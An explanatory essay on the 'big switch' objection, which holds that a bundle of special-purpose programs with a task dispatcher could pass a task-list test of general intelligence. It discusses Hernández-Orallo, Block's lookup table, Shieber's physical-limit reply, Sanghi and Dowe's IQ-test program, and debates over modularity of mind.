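# The "big switch" objection: can a collection of special-purpose programs pass a test of general intelligence?

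## What the objection says and what it is aimed at

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that does well across the wide range of mental work people do, rather than a program for one job such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Researchers disagree about how to recognise such a machine. One common proposal is a task-list evaluation, in which evaluators fix a varied list of tasks in advance, set them to the system, and take a high enough score as a sign of general intelligence.

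The "big switch" objection challenges the inference that a machine has general intelligence because it passes a test made up of a list of tasks. Somebody could write a separate program for each task, add a component that recognises which task has come up, and pass the test with a machine that can do nothing else. People who defend task lists usually reply either that the human mind is itself a set of specialised parts, or that a switch whose parts learn differs from one whose parts never change.

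Both the proposal and the objection appear in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues, 2012), a roadmap for the field that grew out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. It lists 14 areas of human competence, including memory, reasoning, communication and social interaction, and suggests testing machines with tasks that cover all of them. If a system did well on tasks from 90% of the areas, in several different settings, its makers could fairly say they had almost reached human-level general intelligence. The article also names an obvious risk, that narrow programs bundled together in a simple harness (software that decides which one runs) might solve a long list of tasks. It calls this the "so-called" big switch statement approach, so the phrase was probably already in use, and it is unclear who used it first.

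Task lists are still in use. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a recent definition of AGI based on a long battery of questions, divided into sections and subsections much like a psychological test for people. The older OpenAI models GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored 27% and 57% on it. According to the post, the battery is appealing because anything scoring 100% would have to be as versatile as a human. The big switch objection is that this does not follow. The post criticises the definition for a different reason, its reliance on human-centred theories of the mind. There is no agreed replacement for task lists. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a new variant of the Turing test, arguing that the traditional one cannot reliably detect AGI.

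People use lists of tasks to test intelligence because the lists work fairly well for human beings. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes an IQ test as a kind of summary over partly related tasks in memory, logic, spatial processing, mathematics and vocabulary. The summary is informative because a person's performance in different areas is, as Adams and colleagues note, "somewhat correlated", though large gaps between areas are not unusual. So a sample of tasks gives some indication of how the person would do on tasks outside the sample. It gives no such indication for a collection of separately written programs, because how well the collection plays chess has no bearing on how well it does arithmetic or a task for which nobody wrote a program.

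### The switch and its score

The name comes from the switch statement, which in many programming languages compares a value with a list of cases and runs the instructions for the case that matches. In plain words, a program of this sort might look like this.

```
look at the task
if it is chess, run the chess program
if it is bridge, run the bridge program
if it is translation, run the translation program
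if it is an X-ray, run the X-ray program
otherwise, report "unknown task"
```

All the skill, including any skill at chess, is in the programs that these lines call. Each of those programs is a module, which handles one task or one kind of input. The dispatcher recognises the task and chooses the module. Together, the dispatcher and the modules make a switch. The basic objection concerns a fixed switch, whose dispatcher and modules stay the same once somebody has built them. In a learning switch, experience shapes the modules, the dispatcher or both.

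In *AI Evaluation* (2016), the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo gives the example of a robot that uses its cameras to work out whether chess or bridge is laid out in front of it, and then starts the program for that game. An onlooker who saw only those two games might credit the robot with a broad talent for games, but would lose that impression after seeing it fail at draughts.

The usual way of scoring a task list leaves no room for this difference. The standard formula for average performance, in Hernández-Orallo's notation, is

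Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over all tasks μ in M.

Here π is the system under test, M is the set of tasks, and μ is any one of those tasks. R(π, μ) is the system's result on task μ. E means the expected value, roughly the average over many attempts, which matters when the system or the scoring involves chance. The weight p(μ) sets how much each task counts, and the weights add up to one. The score is the sum of each task's expected result multiplied by its weight.

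Take a made-up test with three tasks, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Task | Weight | Fixed switch | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Bridge | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Translation | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Weighted average | | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The two systems tie. Now suppose somebody teaches both a card game invented last week, and the general system scores 0.7 while the switch scores 0 because it has no module for the game. The scores in the table stay at 0.83, because the new game is not in M and so has no term in the sum.

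An examiner can tell the systems apart by reading the rows instead of the average, but only until the builders of the switch find a better translation program. If the dispatcher never makes a mistake, the switch scores the same on each task as its module for that task, so its average is at least as high as that of any single program in the collection. This holds however the tasks are weighted. Scoring each system by its worst task, another measure Hernández-Orallo lists, does not help either, because the builders can improve the weakest module until it is good enough.

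### The argument in steps

Written out, the objection has five premises.

1. A task-list evaluation uses a finite set of tasks, fixed in advance, and takes a high score as showing general intelligence.
2. For each task on the list, somebody could supply a program that does it well enough to pass.
3. A dispatcher could tell from the input which of the tasks it is facing.
4. A fixed switch made of these parts would therefore get a passing score.
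5. A fixed switch is not generally intelligent.

Conclusion: a passing score does not prove that a system is generally intelligent.

The fourth premise follows from the two before it. The premise that a program exists for every task is factual, and whether it is true depends on which tasks are on the list. It is plainly true for chess. It is less obviously true for a test that Adams and colleagues borrow from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot must enter a stranger's house, find the kitchen and make coffee. They think kitchens vary so much that the only reasonably efficient way to do this is to give the robot general learning skills. If they are right, the "module" for coffee would already contain much of what the test was meant to detect.

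Most of the philosophical disagreement is about the fifth premise, because it depends on what "general" means. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) calls a system general if outside users can ask it to do a large number of tasks. By that definition, a switch with ten thousand modules is very general, so the premise is false and a long enough task list measures generality directly. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* likewise finds that the literature usually distinguishes narrow from general intelligence by the range of tasks a system can do.

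The objection needs a more demanding notion. Hernández-Orallo supplies one by redefining the aim of AI as getting machines to do "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". The first requirement for an AGI in the roadmap by Adams and colleagues is similar. The system must take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it. Their example of a system that fails is IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To move its technology to healthcare, people would have had to rewrite much of the program and score the relevant data by hand, which the article compares to performing brain surgery on a person for each new kind of job.

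General intelligence here means the ability to do well on a wide range of tasks, including tasks the system was not prepared for. By this definition the fifth premise is true, because a fixed switch has modules only for the tasks its builders had in mind and cannot make new ones. But the premise is true because of the definition, which a reader who cares only about the range of services a machine can offer has no reason to accept.

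### Four claims that people run together

The objection's conclusion tends to broaden in discussion. At least four claims are called the big switch objection, and they vary widely in strength.

- A switch could pass the test.
- A switch is likely to be what passes.
- A pass is therefore no evidence of general intelligence.
- No test of behaviour could ever be enough.

By itself, the argument supports only the claim that a switch could pass, and therefore that passing does not prove general intelligence. Any further conclusion needs premises not listed above.

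An argument that a switch could pass doesn't show how likely a passing system is to be a switch. That depends on how people build systems, including whether the builders saw the tasks beforehand, how many tasks there were, how much work a module takes compared with a more general method, and whether a prize depended on the result.

The claim that a pass is no evidence is stronger still. Suppose that of every 100 systems that sit a test, 10 are generally intelligent, and 9 of those 10 pass. If one in ten of the other 90 also passes, then 9 of the 18 systems that pass are generally intelligent, so a pass raises the chance that a system is generally intelligent from 10% to 50%. Now suppose that the organisers publish the tasks, the builders write a module for each, and nine in ten of the other systems pass. Then 9 of the 90 systems that pass are generally intelligent, and the chance is still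 10% after a pass. A pass is therefore no evidence only if systems without general intelligence pass as often as systems with it, which is a stronger condition than that such systems can pass.

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) shows how easily the modest conclusion can turn into a stronger one. The paper cites the philosopher Ned Block for the modest conclusion, that performing a task does not suffice to make a system an AGI. A few lines later it holds that benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) show whether a system can produce correct answers but "fail to address" whether general intelligence produced them. This is right if it means that benchmark results do not settle the matter. If it means that they have no bearing on the matter, it depends on some version of the second case above. The paper also makes a useful exception for tests where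 the task is itself the goal, such as reading radiographic images. A hospital that wants its images read correctly can buy the best reader and ignore the objection, because the score is a good measure of the task and the hospital isn't using it to measure anything else.

The argument does not support the claim that no behavioural test could ever be enough. Two of its premises rely on the list of tasks being finite and known beforehand. An examiner can remove that condition and still test only behaviour by setting held-out tasks, which neither the system nor its builders saw before the test. Ruling out all behavioural tests requires a much larger imaginary machine, such as Block's table with a stored reply to every possible conversation.

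### Two early statements

The argument that switches are a practical danger, not just a logical possibility, goes back at least to the early 1990s and research on computer game-playing. Barney Pell, then at Cambridge, thought his field had become too specialised. He illustrated this in *METAGAME* (Pell, 1992) with a puzzle he called the Gamer's Dilemma. A researcher learns that he will soon receive the rules of a game that a group of people and programs already play at a high level. He has a fixed time to write a program, he may not talk to the players beforehand, and his pay depends on how many games the program wins or draws against random members of the group. What advice could experts in computer game-playing give him? Pell reasoned that the more general their advice was, the more general their methods were.

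The most specialised advice would be a list of games with the current champion program for each. Pell gives a sample entry, which names a leading chess machine of the time: "If the game is Chess, then use the latest version of Deep Thought." The list is in effect a big switch, with the worried researcher choosing the program. It is excellent advice for the games it covers but of little use for any other. Pell added that many people in AI were coming to think such a list was all that many game-playing researchers had to offer.

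The puzzle has force because the better-sounding advice also relies on people. If the researcher uses fast brute-force search through possible moves, somebody still has to analyse the game to provide a way of judging positions. If he writes a program that pursues goals and subgoals, he must first find a human expert to say what the goals are. Even the learning programs of the day mostly improved by watching or playing strong opponents, so they still needed an outside source of knowledge. Pell's example is the passed pawn in chess, which has no enemy pawns left to stop it and can become a queen if it reaches the far side of the board. Getting it there takes many careful moves. Two novice programs learning from each other will hardly ever get a pawn that far, so neither is likely to learn that passed pawns are worth having.

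For this reason, Pell objected to judging a program by how well it plays one game. Good play, he wrote, often means that the researcher, rather than the program, has analysed the game well. He added that a program that does more of the analysis itself may lose to highly specialised machines. A test on known games can therefore rank the less general program higher. To address this, he proposed a contest on newly generated games.

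Hernández-Orallo (2014) took much the same view of AI as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation*, his slides for a summer school in A Coruña, he observed that the problems in a benchmark are usually known before the evaluation, sometimes with their solutions, and that most systems embed what their makers have learnt from them. He concluded, "These benchmarks actually evaluate the researchers, not their systems!" The written version, revised in 2016, qualifies this with "in a way" and describes the extreme case, the "big switch", a known technique for succeeding on a benchmark with few problems. The system recognises which problem it is facing and uses a solution hardwired for that problem.

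This switch is cruder than the one in the roadmap by Adams and colleagues. Their switch picks a program that can play any game of chess, whereas Hernández-Orallo's cruder kind may hold only the answer to a single test question. His example of a robot that plays chess and bridge is like theirs, because it switches between whole programs. New questions of the same type are enough to defeat the cruder kind, while a switch between whole programs fails only when a new type of task appears.

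Hernández-Orallo also says that larger sets of problems and researchers' good faith keep the problem in check, so he is not claiming that every high score comes from a switch. His evidence makes it likely that a program that passes is a switch when the set of problems is small and public, and people can find or work out the solutions. He gives much less reason to suspect a switch when the set is large or kept secret until the day of the test.

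Laird, Wray and colleagues worried that good behaviour might reflect clever engineering of the knowledge put into a system more than any property of the system itself. They raised this in *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, after a 2008 workshop at the University of Michigan. They suggested measuring what goes in as well as what comes out, to see how much of a score is due to the researchers. One such measure is how much extra knowledge, training or re-engineering a system needs to reach a given standard on a new task. A fixed switch needs a whole new module for each new task.

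*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes between a "skill program" and an "intelligent system". A skill program is a frozen, task-specific capability, such as a program that can play new levels of one video game. An intelligent system generates skill programs. In these terms, the modules of a fixed switch are skill programs, and the intelligent system is the team of engineers that produced them. The test does not evaluate that team.

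Hernández-Orallo's answer was to separate two kinds of evaluation. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does the job it was made for, and he thinks it is right for specialised systems in engineering or medicine. For systems that must handle jobs nobody foresaw, such as household robots and assistants, he wants ability-oriented evaluation. An ability, in his sense, is a property of a system that helps it perform well over a range of tasks. Spatial ability, for example, helps with driving but is not sufficient for it. General intelligence would be the broadest ability, covering every cognitive task. Ability-oriented evaluation uses tasks to measure an ability, and the examiner has to show that they do measure it.

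That is hard to do, and he presents his proposals as tentative. Borrowing tests from psychology is not simple either. A chapter in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* argues that tests made for people cannot be used directly for an ability-oriented evaluation of AI. An ability test, whatever it is meant to measure, also still consists of a set of exercises. Psychologists usually keep their exercises from the people who will take the test, but once an AI benchmark is public, builders can write a module for each exercise in it.

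## Building a program that passes by switching, and what it costs

Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, describe a small switch they built for a real intelligence test. They noticed that most IQ tests draw on a handful of question formats and listed nine, including number series, word completion, odd one out and questions about pictures. Their program, about 960 lines of Perl, tries to recognise a question's format and then runs a routine written for that format.

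The dispatcher is a crude text matcher, and a small change in the wording of a question was enough to make the program fail. Sanghi and Dowe suggested matching keywords instead of whole phrases, so that "insert", "what" or "which" together with "number", "digit", "sequence" or "series" would indicate a series question. Even then, "What is next in the sequence" could introduce either numbers or letters, so the program would have to check whether the sequence contained only digits. Each added question format creates more chances for this kind of mix-up.

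The modules are simple too. The routine for number series compares the series with a stock of familiar patterns, such as adding or multiplying by a fixed number. According to *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012), it also covers hybrids such as 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, where each number is the sum of the previous two plus two. The word-completion routine searches a list of 25,143 words by brute force. Given "wi..nt", for example, it looks for two letters that finish one word and begin another, such as "se" for "wise" and "sent". The program has no routine for six of the nine question formats. When a question in one of those formats offered n possible answers, Sanghi and Dowe gave the program 1/n of a mark, the average score from guessing.

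They reported these scores.

| Test | Program's IQ score | Human average given for the test |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. test | 108 | 100 |
| Eight Eysenck tests | 95 to 112.5 | 90–110 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| Test from Norway | 60 | 100 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |
| Mean of all twelve | 96.3 | 92–108 |

Eight of the twelve scores are above 100. The mean is somewhat inflated because eight of the tests come from one author, the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and happened to suit the program. If each of the five sources counts once, the mean drops to about 83. Sanghi and Dowe observed that the program did well on mathematics and patterns and badly on general knowledge and language, which is often the reverse of how people perform.

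A person also did some of the dispatcher's work by retyping most of the questions before the program received them, so that "wi..nt" became "2-wi-nt". The experiment is therefore good evidence that simple modules can get a respectable IQ score, but weaker evidence that a program can recognise the questions unaided.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say the Perl program took a third-year student about a quarter of a semester's work. They were replying to the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who in 2011 had challenged AI researchers to give their machines IQ tests. His challenge had an easier level, at which programmers see the types of test in advance, and a harder one, which he thought only a truly intelligent computer could pass. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that the program passed some tests it had never seen, which puts it closer to the harder level than one might expect. But a new test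 can use familiar formats. For example, the program scored slightly better than people on the C-test, a set of series problems that Hernández-Orallo and a colleague had generated using a mathematical measure of complexity. The problems were new, but the program already had a module for their format.

Examiners could easily find questions to defeat the program, and its makers could then improve it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare this to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Each time programs learn to read them, websites need harder ones. IQ questions picked this way would separate people from that year's machines, but we would have no particular reason to think they measured intelligence.

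### What mistakes and gaps do to the score

A switch can lose marks when its dispatcher picks the wrong module or when the right module gives a wrong answer. Suppose a test has ten types of task and a switch has a module for each. The dispatcher picks the right module 98% of the time, the right module answers correctly 95% of the time, and an item sent to the wrong module scores nothing. The switch then gets 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, of the items right.

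Now suppose that a fifth of the items belong to types that the builders did not foresee, and that the switch gets only 5% of those right by luck. In general,

score = c · d · m + (1 − c) · g

where c is coverage (the share of items for which the switch has a working module), d is the dispatcher's accuracy, m is the modules' accuracy and g is the success rate on everything else. With c at 0.8, the score is 0.8 × 0.931 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 75%.

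Improving the existing parts would not help much. Even with a perfect dispatcher and perfect modules, the switch would score only 81%, because it has no module for some of the tasks. But its current 75% might be enough to pass. If the pass mark is 70%, the switch needs modules for only about 74% of the items. Multiple-choice questions with four options make passing easier still, because guessing raises g to 25% and the switch's score to 79%. An examiner who wants unforeseen tasks to count has to include many of them or report the score on them separately.

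### Tasks that combine skills

One format that Sanghi and Dowe discussed but did not program is the question about directions. For example, Joe walks three blocks east, turns right and walks four more. How far is he from where he started? The answer is five blocks, and finding it requires reading the question, tracking Joe's position and applying Pythagoras's theorem. They planned to write a single routine for the whole format, which would pick out words such as "three", "east" and "right turn", convert them to angles and distances, and do the geometry. The routine would not work on a question that combined reading and geometry in another way.

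The work this approach requires grows rapidly with the number of skills a task can combine. Twenty skills can be combined in 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. If every module takes one programmer a week, the twenty basic modules take twenty weeks, and adding all the pairs and triples brings the total to about 26 years. A company could still manage this, since ten programmers could finish in under three years. Sets of four and five add 20,349 modules and about 390 years of work. Covering every possible combination of the twenty skills would take over a million modules and some 20,000 years, even if the order in which a task uses the skills made no difference.

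The obvious solution is to let modules pass their results to one another. Twenty modules might then be enough, but errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, as in the earlier example, a three-step task succeeds about 81% of the time and a five-step task about 70%, unless something checks the intermediate results.

The dispatcher's job also becomes much harder, because recognising a known type of question is no longer enough. Given a task that nobody has listed, the dispatcher has to work out which skills the task needs, in what order, and what each module should pass to the next. A program that could do this reliably for unfamiliar tasks would have a good part of the ability that a test of general intelligence is supposed to detect. So the builder either has to build a huge number of modules or make the switch less like the simple machine in the objection.

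### A stored reply for every conversation

Philosophers have mostly discussed a machine with a separate module for every possible input. It is meant to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge may ask about anything, so the builders can't prepare for a fixed list of tasks. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) traces the idea to a short remark in 1956 by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence. They noted that someone could, in principle, design a machine with a ready-made response to every possible input, and that it would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the ordinary sense.

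Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), worked this out in detail. His machine needs a very long list and a very simple search.

1. The programmers consider every sequence of sentences that people could type in an hour. There are a great many, but the number is finite.
2. They keep only the sequences that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies consistent, they might give those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
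3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B.
4. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, types the fourth sentence of one of them, and carries on like this until the hour is up.

In a version that needs less storage, the programmers store a branching tree with one reply to each thing the judge might say. Either way, the machine is an extreme case of a switch, in which the dispatcher compares text and each module is a single stored sentence.

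Block thought that the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it there. He concluded that being able to reply sensibly to whatever the judge says is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. This view does not require an intelligent being to work as people do. Block would count Martians with quite different mental machinery as intelligent, provided it did not work like his lookup table.

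Block did not think that every computer program owes its intelligence to its programmers. If people built a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, he argued, whatever it then worked out would be its own achievement, much as a child's intelligence does not belong to the parents. He considered the table unintelligent because it works nothing out, and he thought the same would be true of a table produced by a cosmic accident, without any programmers.

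McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes the intuition about the toaster. If cognitive scientists one day wrote a program that models a human mind, an automatic procedure could work out its replies in every possible conversation in advance and store them. The result would be Block's table, although nobody would have written the replies. McDermott argues that people who would call the original program intelligent should say the same of the table, since it is only an "optimized" version of that program. He thinks the whole table is the right thing to compare with a person, whereas Block focuses on how little the machine does when it answers a question.

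*Behaviorism and psychologism* gives a different reply to *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. Neither reply makes the table generally intelligent, since it has responses to everything a judge could type in an hour but none to anything typed after that.

### How big the table would be

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible sequences of 100 words, which is about half a minute of conversation. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Most of these sequences are gibberish, and a builder might hope to leave them out. But Shannon's work on the predictability of English suggests about five bits of information per word, which would still leave roughly 2^500, or 10^150, plausible sequences, far too many to store.

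Block quotes a rough estimate of 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations. McDermott gets a much larger number because he lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time. Even after restricting the judge mostly to common words, he counts about 3.3 × 10^367 possible messages at each turn. He puts the tree for 50 exchanges at about 10^17,500 nodes, though his own figures multiply out to about 10^18,400. The table would also need to store a delay for each reply, since Aunt Bertha would presumably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would notice if she didn't.

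Block's main response is that the table's size does not matter, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. This seems right, but it gives an examiner no reason to suspect that the machine being tested is a lookup table.

He also thought that tricks might make the machine feasible. The judge could keep to Basic English, which has 850 words, although this only reduces the 10^400 sequences to about 10^293. Or the builders could combine a smaller table with methods like those of ELIZA, a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords and was itself a small switch. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it gave "father" priority over "everybody" and produced one of its stock replies about fathers. When it found no keyword,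 it could return to an earlier remark or use a fallback reply. It fooled some people in short conversations, but seldom for long if they set out to test it.

McDermott objects that the tricks used to shrink the table soon become more than tricks. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep", and later asks for the name. A pure table needs a separate set of branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A program that stores the name and inserts it later can use one set for all of them, but it has begun to keep track of the conversation. Shrinking the table enough to fit in the universe would take a vast number of such improvements, and McDermott describes that work as research in AI and computational linguistics. After all that work, nobody could simply assume that the program was as stupid as the original table.

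### Shieber's reply and the short list

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, but argues that a conversation can rule it out, given a weak assumption about physics. Block had considered adding a condition to the definition of intelligence, that the machine must not need exponentially growing resources. He had answered that this would concede his point, because the condition concerns the machine's internal workings. Shieber responds that behaviour can reveal whether a machine meets the condition.

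A memorising machine must store replies for every conversation the judge might start, so its memory must grow exponentially with the length of the test. At five bits per word, each extra word makes the memory about 32 times larger. Shieber asked how much information the universe could hold. He allowed one bit in each cube with sides of about 10^-35 metres, the scale below which physicists think storing information makes no sense. This gave about 10^184 bits, which he rounded up to 10^200. A memory that size can cover only about 670 bits of conversation, or 140 words, which people can speak in less than a minute.

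The result hardly depends on the estimate of how much information the universe can hold. Even if it could hold 10^1200 bits, the machine could converse for only about 800 words, which is less than five minutes. Block had speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible, so that his tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber answers that, according to work on quantum gravity, a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, however finely matter divides.

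Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, accounts for the time a signal needs to reach the stored answer and return. A memory as large as the universe is useless if the reply takes billions of years to arrive. He calculates that a machine using the whole universe as storage could sustain a conversation for at most about 37 seconds if signals took no time, and about 27 seconds if they travelled at the speed of light. A device one mile in radius, with a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimetre, could sustain one for 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words.

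This is a strong reply to the idea that a machine might pass a long, open conversation from memory. Shieber claims only that Block's argument fails to show that the Turing test is insufficient for intelligence once physical limits are taken into account, not that the test is sufficient. The reply also holds only if the judge's questions are unrestricted and the machine can't predict them. If the judge keeps to a conversation the programmers have prepared, the result is what Shieber calls a "cooked demo", which may impress an onlooker but is no evidence of the machine's general abilities.

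The judge also has to stop the machine from borrowing someone else's intelligence. Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Shieber gives a six-line program that does the same with two Turing tests, relaying each judge's messages to the other.

A short public list of tasks fails Shieber's conditions badly. Suppose a benchmark has ten types of task, each with 1,000 published questions. A program could store all 10,000 answers, at 500 characters each, in about five megabytes, which is less than many photographs take up. Shieber's calculation doesn't protect such a benchmark, because it relies on the number of conversations that people could have, and the test never samples from them.

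Fresh questions of the same types would defeat a machine that had memorised its answers, but not one that switches between whole programs. A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would be impractically large, with about 8 × 10^19 entries, but a multiplication routine takes only a few lines. Storage limits therefore constrain a machine that looks up answers, while a switch made of working programs needs very little storage. Sanghi and Dowe's program and its word list would have fitted on a floppy disk.

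## Whether the human mind is itself a set of specialised parts

People often answer the big switch objection with a parity argument, that the objection would count against human beings too. The brain has areas that specialise in recognising faces, understanding speech and controlling the hands, and nobody thinks people are less intelligent for that.

1. Human beings are generally intelligent.
2. The human mind is a set of modules, with something that selects among them.

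Conclusion: a system can be a switch and still be generally intelligent.

If people are generally intelligent switches, then that one example is enough to show that nobody can dismiss a machine merely because it consists of modules and a dispatcher. It does not follow that every switch is generally intelligent, just as the existence of bats does not mean that all mammals can fly.

### Whether people are generally intelligent

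Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, deny that human intelligence is general "in any meaningful way". They argue that evolution adapted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the opposite. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but it is not particularly hard to write programs that play far better than he does. In their view, humans are bad at chess, and Carlsen is good only compared with other humans.

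Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. They said the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

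They are right about that, but general intelligence in the sense used here does not require anyone to solve every possible problem. Carlsen's losses to computers show a limit on how well people play chess, not on the range of things people can learn to do. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves describe that range as wide. They want the field to aim for machines that can learn to outdo people at anything important that people do, and to judge progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. A fixed switch does not adapt, so it would do no better by their standard than by the usual one.

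A similar disagreement followed the forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, which pointed out that people would be hopeless at predicting what a randomly chosen, complicated computer program would do. One reader answered that nothing with limited computing power could make such predictions, and that people have learned to specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, for which evolution had not produced a specialist. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* treats general intelligence as a matter of degree. People cannot sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, but they have a much broader range than a chess machine by almost any measure, which is enough for the parity argument.

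### What counts as a mental module

The premise that the mind is a set of modules is harder to assess, because psychologists use the word "module" in several ways. The philosopher Jerry Fodor began the modern debate with a 1983 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009, substantially revised in 2025) lists nine features that Fodor thought typical of modules, including speed, automatic operation, a narrow subject matter and a characteristic way of breaking down.

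The feature of modules that mattered most to Fodor was encapsulation, which means that a module cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind while it is working. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length have arrowheads that point inwards on one and outwards on the other. The lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, so the visual system apparently cannot use what the person knows.

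Fodor thought that the systems for perception and language were modules of this kind, but that the systems for forming beliefs and making plans were not. Anything a person knows might matter to a new belief. Someone who finds a wet kitchen floor may think of the plumbing, last night's storm, the dog's habits and a remark by a neighbour. People also judge how simple or plausible an explanation is by how well it fits with everything else they believe. An encapsulated module could not draw on such varied knowledge or judge an explanation in this way. If Fodor is right, people have modules for seeing and hearing, but the reasoning that makes them generally intelligent happens outside those modules, so the parity argument fails.

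Evolutionary psychologists, among them Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, proposed that reasoning is modular too, a view known as massive modularity. They argued that our ancestors had to solve the same problems again and again, such as finding food, shelter and mates, and that specialised mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones. Natural selection would therefore have favoured a mind made of many specialised mechanisms, like a Swiss Army knife.

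Critics quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubt that specialised mechanisms are always better than general ones, because a few general mechanisms with access to a library of specialised programs might do just as well. For instance, a cook with a shelf of recipe books can make as many dishes as a row of machines that each make one.

Cosmides also had experimental evidence from a puzzle called the Wason selection task. People see a rule of the form "if p then q" and some cards, and must say which cards they need to turn over to check whether the rule is broken. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition*, describe a version with the rule that anyone who has worked for 15 years receives a pension. People who imagine themselves as workers tend to look for employers who have withheld a pension, while those imagining themselves as employers look for workers who have received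 one undeservedly. The rule is the same in both cases, so a purely logical procedure should lead to the same choices. Cosmides took results like these as signs of a mechanism specialised for catching cheats.

The results show that people don't treat the puzzle as pure logic. They are weaker evidence for a separate module, because general reasoning about what a worker or an employer wants might produce the same choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who lose the ability to reason about social exchange also have other social difficulties, which would be unexpected if a single specialised part had failed.

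Barrett and Kurzban defend massive modularity by defining a module more loosely, as any mechanism that evolved to do a particular job and accepts only certain forms of information. It need not be automatic or encapsulated. By this definition even working memory, which holds faces, sums and plans in mind for a few seconds, consists of modules, since its parts store information in specific formats. They conclude that it is not very useful to ask whether a system "is or is not" modular.

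This definition makes it easy to accept that the mind has specialised parts, but it also makes that premise less useful for defending a switch. A working-memory store that helps with chess, arithmetic and conversation is a module by this definition, but it is very different from the chess program in a switch, which only plays chess. The human mind may well consist of functional parts, as a car does, without being much like a collection of separate programs.

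In his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described the mind as a large number of simple agents, none of them intelligent alone. In his example of a child stacking blocks, one agent builds towers by calling on others that find a block, pick it up and put it down. These agents are much smaller than a chess program, and most of them can help with many activities. Minsky's theory therefore supports the idea that intelligence can come from unintelligent parts more than the idea that each task has its own part.

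### Who sends the work to the right module?

By 2000 Fodor seems to have put less weight on the argument from belief. According to Pinker's *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Fodor allowed that a massively modular system could infer the best explanation of some facts, but thought such a system implausible for other reasons, including a problem about routing.

Barrett and Kurzban explain Fodor's argument with his own example of a mind that has one module for triangles and another for squares. Whatever sends each shape to the right module must accept both triangles and squares, so it is more general than either module. If this sorter is itself made of specialised modules, something else must divide the shapes among those, and the same problem arises. Fodor concluded that a mind made entirely of specialised modules is impossible, because at least one part must accept every kind of input.

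The part that Fodor describes is the dispatcher of a switch. His argument shows that some part of a switch must take in many kinds of input, but that part can do so without much knowledge or intelligence. The dispatcher in Sanghi and Dowe's IQ program was only a crude text matcher, yet it accepted every type of question they gave it. Routing becomes difficult when a task is unfamiliar and nothing on its surface indicates which module would help.

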